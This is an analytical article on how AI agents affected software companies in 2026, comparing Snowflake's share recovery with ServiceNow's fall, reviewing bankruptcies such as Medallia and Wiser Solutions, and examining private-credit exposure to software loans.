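The software companies reply that their products already hold the information agents need. An agent preparing a pay rise, for example, must know who may see salaries, which figure is correct and who has to approve the change. According to Kahn, the companies also argue that people and agents will share the same work for a long time, so customers will want both in one system. Marc Benioff of Salesforce and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have gone further and said their products can succeed "headless", with no screens for people to look at.

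They may be right, and Activant gives a good reason why it depends on the number of agents. If a company uses twenty agents from different suppliers, they all need to share one trusted record, and its owner can charge each of them for access. If everyone uses Claude for everything, Anthropic chooses which database to draw on, and the database companies compete for its business. There is evidence for both from the spring and summer of 2026. According to McKeon, the productivity-software company ClickUp built six AI tools connected to Salesforce, Zendesk and Snowflake, which saved it $200,000 a year on automation software, and it kept the systems of record.

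The reply also depends on customers buying agents from the company that holds their records, and so far many prefer not to. Benioff has repeatedly predicted that companies will fail at building their own AI and buy it from firms like Salesforce. In August, UBS found that many large companies still wanted to build their own. According to 赵, they said that their procedures were too unusual for a standard product, that they wanted control of their data and agents, and that some products were overpriced or disappointing. One company said that no SaaS company sold an AI feature worth buying. This preference threatens the growth of established companies more than their present revenue.

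Sellers can try to protect themselves by charging outside agents for access, and PYMNTS reports that some have started doing so. But a high fee gives customers a reason to leave, and lowering it makes it easier for them to work through the agent instead of the seller's own interface.

### Can anyone test "it depends on the response"?

In April, Matt Garman, who runs Amazon Web Services, made a claim similar to Amodei's. He called AI "enormously disruptive" and a "huge opportunity", and said that software companies that fail to embrace it "are in trouble", according to PYMNTS. AWS rents out computing power for AI, so companies that embrace AI would probably buy more from it. Garman's claim is as hard to test as Amodei's, because either man can wait to see how a company fares before judging whether it responded well.

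Someone could test the claim by rating the companies' responses before the outcomes are known, then counting the failures later. Amodei's advice to rely on the moats that remain gives a rough standard for the ratings. The rater could check how much of a company's revenue still depends on per-seat pricing and whether customers are buying its AI products.

Bankruptcies alone would take a long time to show whether a company's response affects its survival. Suppose an evaluator rates 50 companies as adapting and 50 as not adapting, and six later fail, five of them from the second group. This would be only weak support for Amodei, because even if the response made no difference, chance would put at least five of the six failures in that group about one time in ten. Comparing the two groups' revenue and prices would be faster because every company has them.

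A fair test would also have to account for how healthy companies were to begin with. Healthy companies can afford to change their prices and buy start-ups, so they will tend to look adaptable and survive even if those changes do nothing. A weak company may have no good response available. Activant points out that the usual defences interfere with each other: moving away from per-seat pricing lowers revenue when investors are already nervous, and buying a start-up with shares costs more after the share price has fallen. If many companies followed Amodei's advice promptly and failed anyway, that would count against the claim that the outcome depends on the response, because their fate would have depended on their position in 2026.

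His argument would also be weakened if, in a few years, the companies with the most complicated code could still raise their prices and keep their customers while good imitations sold for much less. That would mean complex code protected them better than he thought, or that it was never their main protection. If total spending on software fell, he would be wrong about the industry growing.

The absence of bankruptcies is weaker evidence against him, at least at first, because he said only that failures were "very possible". If AI gave each of 100 software companies an independent 1% chance of going bankrupt in a year, there would still be a 37% chance that none did.

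## Late May to December 2026: Snowflake recovers and ServiceNow falls further

Between Amodei's warning on 5 May and 4 December, Snowflake's shares roughly doubled and ServiceNow's fell by about a tenth. ServiceNow's shares rose by two-thirds from late June to late October, which left them only 2% down for the year, and then fell 44% in a little over five weeks.

The table pairs the closest dates on which each company's price is known. Growth refers to main revenue (product revenue at Snowflake, subscription revenue at ServiceNow) and includes results published on the evening of the date listed.

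| Snowflake | Shares, year to date | Growth | ServiceNow | Shares, year to date | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | −35% | 30% | 5 May | −39% | 22% |
| 27 May | −19% | 34% | 22 July | About −38% | 24.5% |
| 2 September | +40% | 37% | 8 September | −12% | 24.5% |
| 9 October | +68% | 37% | 28 October | −2% | 21% |
| 2 December | +36% | 45% | 20 November | −43% | 21% |
| 4 December | +34% | 45% | 4 December | −45% | 21% |

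The published year-to-date changes imply start-of-year prices of about $219 for Snowflake and $153 for ServiceNow. The last row uses intraday prices from two MarketBeat articles, $294.03 from *Snowflake (NYSE:SNOW) Shares Up 3.7% Following Analyst Upgrade* and $84.45 from *ServiceNow (NYSE:NOW) Stock Price Down 3.8% After Analyst Downgrade*.

### Snowflake's three reports

Snowflake's shares began to recover before the company reported new results. They were down 19% for the year just before it reported on 27 May, according to IBTimes UK's *Snowflake Stock Price*, so they had already risen by about a quarter in three weeks. That evening, Snowflake announced 33% growth in total revenue and raised its product revenue forecast for the year from $5.66 billion to $5.84 billion (*Product revenue of $1.33 billion in the first quarter*, 2026). The shares rose by as much as 40% the next morning. Mint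 (2026) dates an 87% monthly gain to April, but the gain must have come in May, because the shares were still close to their low for the year when Amodei spoke.

Snowflake also announced an agreement to spend $6 billion on Amazon's computing capacity over five years, more than double what it had promised in 2023. Snowflake runs its platform on other companies' computers, buying capacity at wholesale rates and reselling it at a margin. The deal shows that its managers expected much heavier use, and it should lower Snowflake's costs. The risk is that its commitment stays the same even if customers cut their usage, which they can do at any time.

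On 2 September, Snowflake (2026) reported that product revenue had grown by 37% and raised its forecast again, to $6.07 billion. The shares were already up 40% for the year and rose by as much as 26% the next morning. They probably closed about 17% up, because 24/7 Wall St.'s *Snowflake (SNOW) Reaches $368.89, Up 3.5% Past Its Prior 52-Week High* (2026) puts the 9 October high only 3.5% above the 3 September one.

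The third report was the strongest for revenue. Snowflake (2026) announced on 2 December that product revenue had grown by 45%, the fourth consecutive quarter of accelerating growth, and that it now expected $6.23 billion for the year. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Snowflake's shares surge as strong revenue growth and guidance outweigh earnings miss* that the shares rose more than 10% that evening. They closed 5.1% lower the next day. Adjusted profit was 57 cents a share, below the 60 cents analysts had expected, and Snowflake forecast slightly slower growth of 40% to 41% for the next quarter. Salesforce had also published a weak forecast on the evening of 2 December, which pulled down software shares in general.

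Growth in Snowflake's contracted revenue not yet booked slowed throughout the year, from 42% in the year to January to 38%, 30% and then 21% in the year to October. The October total was $9.57 billion, slightly lower than in January. This is less alarming at a company that charges by consumption, because customers who use the platform faster also run down their commitments faster. But it means that more of Snowflake's growth now depends on usage that customers have not committed to.

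### How much AI adds to Snowflake's growth

*AI And Data Momentum* (Whiting, 2026) describes two AI agents that Snowflake sells. CoCo writes code and works with data. CoWork, which is unrelated to Anthropic's Cowork, is an assistant for office staff. At the restaurant chain Chipotle, analysts use CoCo to build software, and the operations team asks CoWork questions about the business. By the end of October, about 12,100 customer accounts used CoCo and 8,500 used CoWork.

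In September, Ramaswamy credited the AI products with "approximately half of the acceleration", according to Reuters. Product revenue growth had risen to 37%, from 34% one quarter earlier and 29% three quarters earlier. Half of that increase is 1.5 or 4 percentage points of the 37, depending on the starting quarter.

Ramaswamy also said that customers who use AI on Snowflake use the rest of the platform more. AI may be causing the extra use, or the customers who adopt AI first may be the ones whose usage was growing anyway. Snowflake has not published figures that distinguish between these explanations.

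AI also helps Snowflake win customers from older systems. In the quarter to October, 55% of customers' moves to Snowflake used its AI migration tools, according to MarketBeat's *What Snowflake (SNOW) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. The networking company Cisco used CoCo to help move 1.2 petabytes of data and finished a year early. Easier switching helps Snowflake as long as more customers arrive than leave.

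Some of the new revenue comes at the expense of other software companies. Ramaswamy said customers first pay for CoWork out of their budgets for business intelligence software, which turns data into charts and reports. Snowflake replaced its own supplier of such software with CoWork and dashboards it built itself. Investors feared this kind of substitution in February, but here an established software company gained from it.

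AI revenue is also less profitable. In May, Snowflake expected $5.84 billion of product revenue and an adjusted gross margin of 75%. By December it expected more revenue but a margin of 73.5%:

- May forecast: $5.84 billion × 75% = $4.38 billion of gross profit.
- December forecast: $6.232 billion × 73.5% = $4.58 billion.

If the margin on the original $5.84 billion did not change, the extra $392 million of revenue brings only about $200 million of gross profit, or 51 cents per dollar instead of 75. Ramaswamy said Snowflake was negotiating with suppliers and making its systems more efficient to improve the margin. The company still lost $229 million in the quarter, though it had lost more a year earlier.

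### ServiceNow's summer recovery

ServiceNow's shares closed at $89.52 on 25 June (Hupp, 2026, *ServiceNow (NYSE:NOW) Shares Up 10.2%*), a little below their price on the day of the warning. On 22 July they fell 6.5% after a report that OpenAI was planning Presence, a product for running AI agents inside large organisations. ServiceNow published its results that evening, and the shares regained almost all of the loss in late trading.

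Subscription revenue had grown by 24.5%, faster than in the previous quarter. But Kahn (2026), in *Wall Street is finally starting to buy ServiceNow CEO Bill McDermott’s story*, noted that some analysts thought a price change on 1 July had led customers to renew early, and that ServiceNow said some US government deals had closed a quarter sooner than expected. Both would make later quarters look worse.

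The larger rally came in late August, after Salesforce reported revenue growth of 10.8%. Annual revenue from Agentforce, its AI agent product, had more than tripled to $1.5 billion. Salesforce's shares rose 22.6% in a day. Benioff told analysts it was time for "this nonsense of this SaaSpocalypse" to stop. By then, ServiceNow shares had risen 25% in a month, according to *AI Isn't Eating SaaS* (Sirois, 2026).

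Fortune published the fullest version of Benioff's argument that week. In *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, Henriques (2026), writing with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian, argued that investors had the threat backwards because AI models are becoming interchangeable, which makes the data they work on the scarce resource. An agent trying to close a sale has to look up the customer, record the conversation and store the contract, and Salesforce already holds years of that history for most large companies.

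This is a good argument that Salesforce's customers will keep its database, but a weaker one that they will pay more for it. Agentforce's $1.5 billion was only about 3% of the revenue Salesforce expected for the year. Sirois, who was also enthusiastic, pointed out that only $100 million of the increase in Salesforce's forecast came from its existing business. Investment gains made up $2.53 of its $5.90 profit per share. A 22.6% rise in one day was large for results like these, which suggests that investors had been too pessimistic, were now too optimistic, or both.

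ServiceNow's shares kept rising. They closed at $134.21 on 8 September, according to Wallace's *ServiceNow (NYSE:NOW) Stock Price Down 2.4%* (2026), and at $150.13 on 28 October.

### How ServiceNow responded to AI

ServiceNow was early to do roughly what Amodei recommended. It sells its own agents, including Arc, which takes on long-running everyday tasks for an employee, and others that handle security incidents. It also sells AI Control Tower, which lets a company see, restrict and shut off the agents it runs, including those from other suppliers. More than 500 customers, about 6% of the total, were using Control Tower by August.

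ServiceNow bought some of this technology by acquiring Moveworks, which makes AI assistants for employees, and Armis, which finds and protects the devices on a company's network. Armis cost $7.75 billion. McDermott plans to sell Control Tower to customers who are worried about uncontrolled agents, then sell them the rest of the platform.

In October ServiceNow released Flow, a service desk that works inside chat channels and runs outside its main platform. It looks like an answer to IT-support start-ups such as Console. That month ServiceNow also arranged for users of Google's Gemini assistant to complete ServiceNow tasks without opening ServiceNow. It thereby accepted the arrangement that worried investors, in which staff work in another company's agent. This threatens its revenue less than it once would have, since half of its new business no longer depends on seats, according to Sirois.

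McDermott argues that AI depends on software like his. "AI thinks, but workflow acts", he told Kahn. In his view, a language model's answer is only probably right, which is not good enough for running payroll, so a company needs software with fixed steps, permissions and approvals to carry out what the model suggests. He also said that cheap specialised models can handle most business tasks, so customers need not depend on the most advanced ones.

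The first part is convincing for the kind of work ServiceNow does. But it shows only that somebody must supply the workflow, and OpenAI was apparently preparing to compete for that business. Sanofi had already decided to build much of its own workflow. Anthropic and OpenAI both joined an alliance around Control Tower in October, which is mildly encouraging for McDermott, though both companies work with many software sellers.

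ServiceNow measures its progress by the annual value of its contracts for AI products. It began 2026 with a year-end target of $1 billion, then raised it to $1.5 billion and, in October, to $1.7 billion. That would be about 11% of its subscription revenue. The "up 70%" in its October release is the rise in the target since January, not growth in the contracts.

### The 27% fall in October

On 28 October, ServiceNow (2026) reported that subscription revenue had grown by 21%, above the top of its forecast. It had 680 customers with contracts worth more than $5 million a year, up from 603 at the end of 2025.

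The shares closed 27% lower the next day, at $109.67 (Schneider, Köhler and colleagues, 2026, *US-Softwarekonzern ServiceNow belastet*). During the day they were on course for their worst day since the company went public in 2012, according to finanzen.at's *ServiceNow Stock Just Plunged More Than 20% in a Single Day* (2026). Many articles give a fall of 19%, which is how far the shares had dropped that morning, when Moadel (2026) wrote *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target*.

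The main disappointment was ServiceNow's forecast for contracted revenue due within twelve months. This revenue had grown by 21% at the end of September. ServiceNow expected growth of 18.5% at the end of December, but analysts had expected 19% or a little more.

Some reports made the outlook seem worse than that. Moadel compared ServiceNow's revenue forecast for the next quarter, about $4.25 billion, with an analysts' estimate of $4.36 billion. But the forecast covers only subscriptions, as *ServiceNow Aktienanalyse* (2026) shows, and the estimate is almost certainly for total revenue. Some reporters made the same mistake about Snowflake in February. Subscriptions are 97% of ServiceNow's revenue, so its forecast implies a total of about $4.38 billion, slightly more than analysts expected.

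Mastantuono, the chief financial officer, said contracted revenue would slow partly because some customers had renewed early, as the sceptics had suspected in July. An invented contract shows why this was less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a customer pays $12 million a year, its contract ends on 31 December and its new term starts the next day:

| | Contracted for the next twelve months, at 30 September | The same, at 31 December |
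|---|---|---|
| Customer renews in December | $3 million | $12 million |
| Customer renews in September | $12 million | $12 million |

Early renewals raise the September figure and leave the December figure unchanged. If they were the main cause, September's 21% was too high and December's 18.5% is closer to ServiceNow's real growth rate.

Boursorama's *ServiceNow se fait étriller suite à ses prévisions* reports two other reasons the company gave. Some contracts contain terms that keep revenue out of the measure. ServiceNow was also giving customers extra help to set up AI products and counting the income as services, which would reduce subscription growth by about half a percentage point. Bank of America calculated that the forecast was still below expectations after allowing for all this, but attributed the shortfall to early difficulties in a new business rather than a lasting fall in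 demand. Citi was more worried and cut its forecast of subscription growth in 2027 to about 18%. ServiceNow's target of more than $30 billion in subscription revenue by 2030 requires growth of about 17% a year.

Growth without acquisitions was lower still. finanzen.at's *ServiceNow Guides to Slower Backlog Growth* (2026) pointed out that the release gave no figure for it. In April, ServiceNow had expected Armis to add about 1.25 percentage points to contracted revenue growth. If Armis was still adding that much, the December forecast was for about 17% growth without it.

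The AI contracts should have helped more than they did. They passed $1 billion in annual value by the end of June, so the new target implies up to $700 million more in the second half of the year. That is about 5% of the contracted revenue due within twelve months, but ServiceNow expected that revenue to grow more slowly. Perhaps customers were buying AI products partly in place of other ServiceNow products, or the rest of the business was slowing faster than the company as a whole. Either would be bad news for a company that relies on AI for its growth. McDermott said that real acceleration from AI would come in 2027, as customers put more of it to use, according to Asianet Newsable's *NOW Stock Declines Double Digits After Hours On Earnings Miss* (2026).

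Even so, 27% is a large fall for a forecast that was about a percentage point too low. In the simple valuation model, it corresponds to investors cutting their estimate of permanent growth from 5% a year to about 3.2%. The shares had also risen by two-thirds since June, so many shareholders had bought them because they expected that growth was speeding up.

### The sell-offs of November and December

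On 17 November Salesforce fell 9.5%, ServiceNow 6.6% and the software fund IGV 3.3%, though Salesforce had published no results. *Salesforce Aktie* (2026), an article on the German site AktienCheck, repeats two explanations from other outlets. One was that a series of prominent technology failures had made investors worry that software companies were especially exposed to misuse of AI. The other was that fund managers were selling software shares so they could buy Anthropic's, which were about to go on sale.

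If fund managers did sell for that reason, Anthropic cost software companies' shareholders money without taking any of the companies' customers. That motive is plausible, because a manager with a fixed sum for technology shares has to sell some to buy others. But the manager still had to choose which shares to sell, and may have picked software because of AI. ServiceNow ended the week at $87.61, down 42.8% for the year.

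The shares steadied, closing at $92.80 on 27 November, according to *ServiceNow Aktie* (2026). The same article reported that the company was cutting more jobs and that Keirstead of UBS had lowered his target price from $140 to $100.

Salesforce then reported results on 2 December and forecast revenue of $12.14 billion to $12.29 billion for its next quarter. The midpoint was only 1% below analysts' expectations, but contracted revenue was also likely to grow more slowly. Salesforce shares fell 10.5% during the next day, according to CNA's *Salesforce tumbles on gloomy outlook, drags down software stocks*, and Workday and Intuit fell more than 5%. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein said that opinion about software and AI was "quite fragile and flips quickly". *Im Sog der Software-Sorgen* reports that ServiceNow lost 2.5% that day and closed at $87.75. It fell another 3.8% on 4 December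 after the bank KeyCorp cut its target price to $80.

Salesforce's forecast weakens Henriques' case more than it weakens Benioff's claim that customers were staying. In December, Salesforce still had its data and its customers, but it had not yet shown that AI would make either more valuable.

### Why the two companies separated

By 4 December investors valued Snowflake at roughly $104 billion, about 16 times its expected revenue for the year. ServiceNow was worth about $88 billion, or 5.4 times its revenue, although it was profitable and had more than twice Snowflake's revenue.

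Pricing is part of the reason Snowflake recovered while ServiceNow fell further, since Snowflake earns money from agents' queries and ServiceNow can lose seats to agents. Snowflake's revenue did grow faster as its customers used more AI. But ServiceNow's results show no clear sign of lost seats, and half of its new business no longer depends on them. Its shares also rose by two-thirds in four months without any change in how it charges. Pricing probably better explains why AI affects Snowflake's revenue almost at once and ServiceNow's gradually.

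Another explanation is that Snowflake holds data, while ServiceNow mostly runs workflows. UBS deserves some credit for saying in April that companies managing corporate data were the safest. But Salesforce doesn't fit this explanation well, because it holds one of the largest stores of business data in the world and its shares still fell about as much as any company's in November and December. Holding customers' data may stop them from leaving but not lead them to spend more.

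Growth best explains the timing of the share-price moves. Snowflake's growth increased in every quarter, and its shares made their largest gains after it reported results. ServiceNow's shares recovered after its growth rose from 22% to 24.5%, then collapsed when growth fell back to 21% and the company forecast slower growth in contracts. Salesforce's shares rose after a higher forecast and fell after a weak one. The exception is 3 December, when Snowflake's shares fell after its best quarter of the year, but lower margins and Salesforce's forecast can account for that.

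But the difference in growth itself needs explaining. If AI is the reason that Snowflake's customers use more and ServiceNow's commit to less, then the growth figures reflect the effect of AI. However, ServiceNow was bound to slow down at some point, with almost $16 billion of subscription revenue, and it might have slowed in the same quarter without AI agents.

The autumn fall in AI shares hurt Snowflake too. One of its directors sold shares on 6 November at an average of $275.92, according to MarketBeat's *Snowflake (NYSE:SNOW) Stock Falls 5% After Earnings Miss*. That was 25% below the high of four weeks earlier. But another director sold at $293.43 on 19 November, two days after the software sell-off. ServiceNow fell a further 20% between the end of October and 20 November, so the general decline cannot fully explain its fall.

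On 4 December the two moved in opposite directions again, with Snowflake up 3.7% during the day and ServiceNow down 3.8%. The Nasdaq Composite, an index weighted towards technology companies, fell 2.4% after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing for two months, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*. That news ought to have helped ServiceNow, which OpenAI threatens, and hurt Snowflake, which depends on enthusiasm for AI. Banks had changed their target prices for both companies that day, which probably mattered more.

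### ServiceNow adapted and its shares still fell

ServiceNow does well by the rough standard implied by Amodei's advice. It has reduced its dependence on seat-based pricing, customers are buying its AI products, and Control Tower relies on trust, permissions and connections to other systems, which cheap code does not replace. Its shares still lost almost half their value in the year. So in at least one case, responding quickly did not prevent a loss of market value, the milder of the harms Amodei described.

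His claim could still be true. He said the outcome depends on how a company responds, but he didn't say a good response always works. ServiceNow might have fallen further if it had done nothing. It also has plenty of time before bankruptcy becomes possible, because it expects to turn 36% of its 2026 revenue, or about $5.8 billion, into free cash flow. At the end of September it had about $7 billion in cash and securities against $7.5 billion of debt. McDermott may also be right that the benefits will arrive in 2027.

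Adapting also cost ServiceNow money. It borrowed and spent cash on acquisitions, which raised its interest bill and contributed to October's small profit shortfall. UA.News' *ServiceNow shares fall 24% after quarterly report* (2026) reports that, according to Citi's Tyler Radke, investors were also unhappy with the slow return on a new team of engineers who build AI products at customers' offices. A company that adapts quickly has to spend this money before it can show whether the spending was worthwhile.

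Snowflake also adapted, with its own agents and partnerships. If both companies responded promptly and only one prospered, something other than the response made the difference, most likely each company's position when AI agents arrived. Snowflake was already selling something that agents use a lot of. A defender of the condition could still argue that ServiceNow responded in the wrong way, perhaps by buying a security company when it should have cut prices, and two companies are too few to settle the question.

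The answer also depends on the date. On 28 October, ServiceNow's shares were down 2% for the year and its AI contracts were growing quickly. It looked like the incumbent Amodei had described, one that notices the threat, changes course and does well. By the next evening, the shares had lost more than a quarter of their value, though the company's products and strategy had not changed.

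## Whether software companies went bankrupt in 2026

ServiceNow, Salesforce and Snowflake were all still in business in December. The clearest failures of 2026 were two privately owned software companies with heavy debts. Wiser Solutions filed for bankruptcy in April, and Medallia's lenders took it over in June. Small private companies can close without press coverage, so others probably failed too.

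### Why debt matters more than the share price

Take a software company with $400 million of revenue, $300 million of costs and $700 million of debt at 10% interest. Its revenue then falls by 15%, and it can't cut its costs:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $400 million | $340 million |
| Costs | $300 million | $300 million |
| Operating profit | $100 million | $40 million |
| Left after $70 million of interest | $30 million | −$30 million |

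Without the debt, the company would still make $40 million a year. Investors who once valued it at 20 times its profit at the time, or $2 billion, might now pay only 8 times its current profit, or $320 million. Its owners would have lost 84% of their money, but the company could keep operating. With the debt, it falls $30 million short each year, and the business is worth less than half of what it owes.

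The company can absorb a fall in revenue no larger than its operating profit minus its interest. That is 30 out of 400, or 7.5% of revenue, compared with 25% if it had no debt. In the earlier example of seat compression, a seller lost about 10% of its revenue each year as contracts came up for renewal. One year of such losses would leave this company unable to pay its interest.

The example is harsh because the company's costs stay fixed. A real company could close the gap by cutting costs by 10%, perhaps by spending less on sales, or cover it from savings for a while.

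But fear of AI can also help to bankrupt an indebted company that hasn't lost any revenue. Suppose a company owes $700 million and its profit stays at $100 million, but investors come to value it at 7 times profit instead of 20. The business is then worth only as much as its debt. It can still pay the interest, but when the loan falls due it will need a new one to repay it, and few lenders will want to lend the full value of the business.

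### Medallia and Wiser Solutions

Medallia's software collects and analyses feedback from customers and employees. Thoma Bravo, a private equity firm, bought it in 2021 for $6.4 billion. Lenders provided $1.8 billion for the purchase, according to OnlyCFO's *Thoma Bravo's $5B Medallia Loss*. By April 2026 Medallia owed $3 billion to Blackstone, KKR, Apollo and Antares, as CNA's *Thoma Bravo nears agreement to turn software firm Medallia over to creditors* reports. Part of the increase was interest that the lenders let Medallia add to the debt instead of paying in cash.

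Blackstone refused to extend that arrangement in late 2025. Medallia's debt payments were going to rise by about $100 million, to $300 million a year, while its annual profit was about $200 million, according to Минфин's *Рекордные убытки в сфере частного кредитования* (2026). Medallia was therefore heading for a shortfall even if it kept every customer.

Thoma Bravo gave up Medallia in June. The firm and its co-investors lost the $5.1 billion they had put in, but the business itself did not go bust. The lenders reduced its debt and provided $150 million of new capital, according to destinationCRM's *Medallia to Change Ownership...Again* (2026). Customers kept their software, and Brad Marshall, Blackstone's head of private credit, called Medallia "a profitable business".

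AI was at most one of several causes of Medallia's problems. Marshall had said in February that the company was underperforming because of "execution-driven issues", not AI. Blackstone lends to many software companies, so it has a reason to play down AI. The timing supports Marshall, though, because Blackstone ended the deferral before Claude Cowork existed. Thoma Bravo had also spent $2 billion on another company in the field, Verint, in August 2025 and left Medallia out of its plans. But CNA reports that fear of AI had lowered Medallia's valuation, which probably made it harder to sell or refinance.

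AI played even less of a part at Wiser Solutions, which collects and analyses price and product data for brands and retailers. Wiser filed for Chapter 11 on 26 April, nine days before Amodei's warning. This American procedure lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. *Retail Data Co. Wiser Solutions Hits Ch. 11 With $563M In Debt* (Wittenberg, 2026) puts Wiser's debt at about $563 million. *Wiser Solutions Files for Chapter 11 Bankruptcy in Texas* (Rahadiana, 2026) reports that the company's filing estimated its liabilities in a lower range of $100 million to $500 million.

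Wiser's restructuring officer gave the court three reasons for its bankruptcy, according to ElevenFlo. Software from an acquired company had proved "unwieldy and expensive" to combine with Wiser's own, so Wiser had to run both. It had been spending more cash than it took in for several months. In February, William Seybold had won a $15 million judgment against it. AI was not among the reasons, though it would have been a convenient excuse for a company whose acquisitions had gone wrong. That is fairly good evidence that AI wasn't the main problem.

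In June the court approved a sale to Wiser's main lender for $90 million, according to ElevenFlo (2026). The lender paid by cancelling debt. The price was about 16% of the debt Wittenberg reports.

Character.AI, which filed for Chapter 11 in October, runs chatbots for consumers and doesn't sell business software. Its chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Its costs in 2025 were $18.5 million a month, mostly for computing, but its revenue that December was only $2.8 million. BetaKit's *Is Character.ai the first AI domino?* argues that it had no moat, because users could create similar characters with a general AI model. Of the three failures, this one is closest to the mechanism Amodei described, but with costs that high the company would probably have run out of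 money anyway.

Software companies with too much debt also failed before the 2026 sell-off. Anthology, which sells software to schools and universities, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in September 2025, according to Davis Polk's *Anthology chapter 11 filing and DIP financing*.

### Private lenders and software loans

Much of the software industry's debt is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, often to riskier companies or to pay for buyouts. Software makes up 19.6% of the loans in an index of about $550 billion of private credit, according to Swedroe's *Private Credit Q3 2026 Performance Review*. Bloomberg's *Private Credit Fears Deepen With UBS Warning of 15% Defaults* mentions estimates as high as 40%, but these cover only loans to companies that private equity firms own.

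In February, UBS analysts put the default rate for private credit at 3% to 5% and warned that it could reach 15% if AI disrupted borrowers quickly and severely. It had not come close by the autumn, though measures of it vary widely:

| Measure | Latest rate | Previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Houlihan Lokey, by value of loans | 1.5% (July to September) | 0.8% |
| Houlihan Lokey, by number of loans | 3.7% (July to September) | 2.5% |
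| Proskauer | 2.41% (July to September) | 2.51% |
| Cliffwater, loans no longer accruing interest | 1.9% (end of September) | 1.8% |

*Fed Rate Hike Squeezes an Already Stressed Private Credit Sector* (Noto, 2026) reported the highest figure, a record 6.3% for August. The figures differ partly because they count different things. The investment bank Houlihan Lokey includes companies that have paid on time but broken another term of the loan, such as a limit on debt relative to profit. *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* (Noto, 2026) attributed about 98% of the third-quarter increase in Houlihan Lokey's figure to these breaches, which often end with the lender waiving or changing the term.

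Healthcare, not software, had the highest default rate in Houlihan Lokey's figures, at 7.1% by number of loans, followed by consumer companies at 4.6%. According to 龙, in *私募信贷风险暗涌*, the Wall Street Journal found that bad loans at funds run by Ares, Blackstone, Blue Owl and Golub had reached their highest level since at least 2021, but these too were mostly in healthcare and in industries hit by oil prices. Fund managers feared that software would be next, and there was some sign of this by the autumn. The law firm Proskauer (2026) reported that software and technology defaults had risen in the third quarter even though its overall default rate fell.

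Default rates can also stay low because lenders let struggling companies postpone their interest, as Medallia's did. This is called payment in kind. At the end of 2025, more than a third of private loans to software companies allowed it, but only about 5% of borrowers were using it, according to Finance News Network's *Private Credit Lenders Offer Debt Concessions*. If the company in the example postponed all its interest for two years, its debt would grow from $700 million to $847 million and its yearly interest to about $85 million. The largest fall in revenue it could absorb would then shrink from 7.5% to less than 4%.

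The law firm Goodwin found this kind of strain across private credit, not only in software. The November issue of its *Debt Download* (2026) reports that in a sample of large lenders, 376 loans switched to postponed interest in the second quarter, while only 64 new loans started with it. The lenders valued their loans with postponed interest at an average of 92 cents on the dollar, down from almost 94 at the start of the year.

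Swedroe is more optimistic. Private lenders valued their software loans at 97% of face value at the end of September, and most of the markdowns came in the first quarter, when fear of AI was spreading. But the lenders set these values themselves, and the loans rarely trade. Before the takeover, one fund valued Medallia's debt at 79 cents on the dollar and another at 74.

Leveraged loans, which banks sell to many investors, do have market prices. Software loans in this market had lost 6.3% for the year by the end of June but only 1.7% by the end of September, according to Goodwin. But by late November, buyers wanted a yield of more than 13% on software loans, up from about 9% earlier in the year, according to EconoTimes' *Software Loan Yields Rise Above 13% as $65 Billion Maturity Wall Nears* (2026). If the company in the example had to refinance at 13%, its interest would rise to $91 million,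 and a fall in revenue of just over 2% would use up the rest of its profit.

### JPMorgan's lending

JPMorgan was already treating software loans as riskier two months before Dimon appeared with Amodei. In February, Dimon criticised lenders for doing "dumb things" and repeated an earlier warning about "cockroaches" in the credit markets, Bloomberg reported. In early March, he told investors that the bank was being more careful about lending against software assets, according to a Financial Times report that Pardesi (2026) summarised for Reuters on 11 March.

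The same report revealed that JPMorgan had marked down loans to software companies that private-credit funds held. The funds pledge their loans as security when they borrow from JPMorgan, so a markdown reduces how much they can borrow. If a fund pledges $100 million of software loans and JPMorgan lends it 60% of their value, the fund receives $60 million. If the bank then lowers its valuation to $90 million, it will lend only $54 million. The fund has to repay $6 million or pledge more loans, and it has less money to lend to other software companies.

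JPMorgan's decision to revalue loans affected only a few of its borrowers, according to Reuters. Most rival banks couldn't have done the same, because their agreements don't let them revalue a loan before the borrower gets into trouble, according to The Daily Upside.

This is the best evidence of how seriously Dimon's bank took the risk to software companies, but it isn't a forecast that they would fail. A person close to the bank told Reuters it was important to revalue loans "when markets warrant it rather than waiting for a crisis to come along". Prices of traded software loans had already fallen, so a careful lender would have acted even if it expected most borrowers to survive.

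On 17 November, JPMorgan's analysts forecast that the default rate on leveraged loans would rise from 1.96% in October to 4.5% in 2027 and 4.75% in 2028, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Warns Leveraged-Loan Defaults Set to Double in 2027* (2026). They attributed the rise to disruption from AI, older industry problems, and debt that falls due in 2028 and 2029. The forecast covers all industries. Even if software loans defaulted at twice the 2027 rate, more than nine in ten would avoid default that year. The analysts had counted only 17 defaults so far in 2026 across leveraged loans and high-risk bonds.

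### Why failures may come later

Private equity firms bought many software companies in 2021 and 2022 with seven-year loans that required little repayment until they matured. About $140 billion of loans to riskier companies come due in 2028 and $160 billion in 2029, according to the December issue of Goodwin's *Debt Download* (2026). Software and IT services companies owe about a third of that total, or roughly $100 billion. EconoTimes puts software's share at $65 billion, perhaps because it leaves out IT services.

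A company usually refinances a large loan 18 to 24 months before it is due, according to Realtid's *Riskkapitalets skuldmur*. For a loan due in June 2028, that means between June and December 2026. Solera, which makes software for vehicle servicing, has about $8 billion of loans due in 2028 and 2029. It had hoped to repay them by selling shares to the public in 2024, but the sale never happened. Its loans now trade at 77 to 93 cents on the dollar.

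Other companies have gotten more time to repay their loans. The owner of symplr, a healthcare-software company, put another $175 million into the company, and in return the lenders extended symplr's loans to 2030 and 2031. Such extensions are common across all industries. In the first nine months of 2026, they helped reduce the leveraged loans due by the end of 2027 from $56 billion to $18.9 billion, leaving few companies with a large loan to repay soon.

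When software companies can't get a loan extension, lenders increasingly press the owners to sell instead of taking over the company themselves, according to Goodwin. Bankruptcy counts don't include these sales. A forced sale can cost the owners most of their investment while the software stays on the market under a new name.

Customer contracts also delay the effect of AI, in some cases until late 2028. Many software companies will therefore have to persuade lenders to renew their loans at about the time the last of their older contracts come up for renewal.
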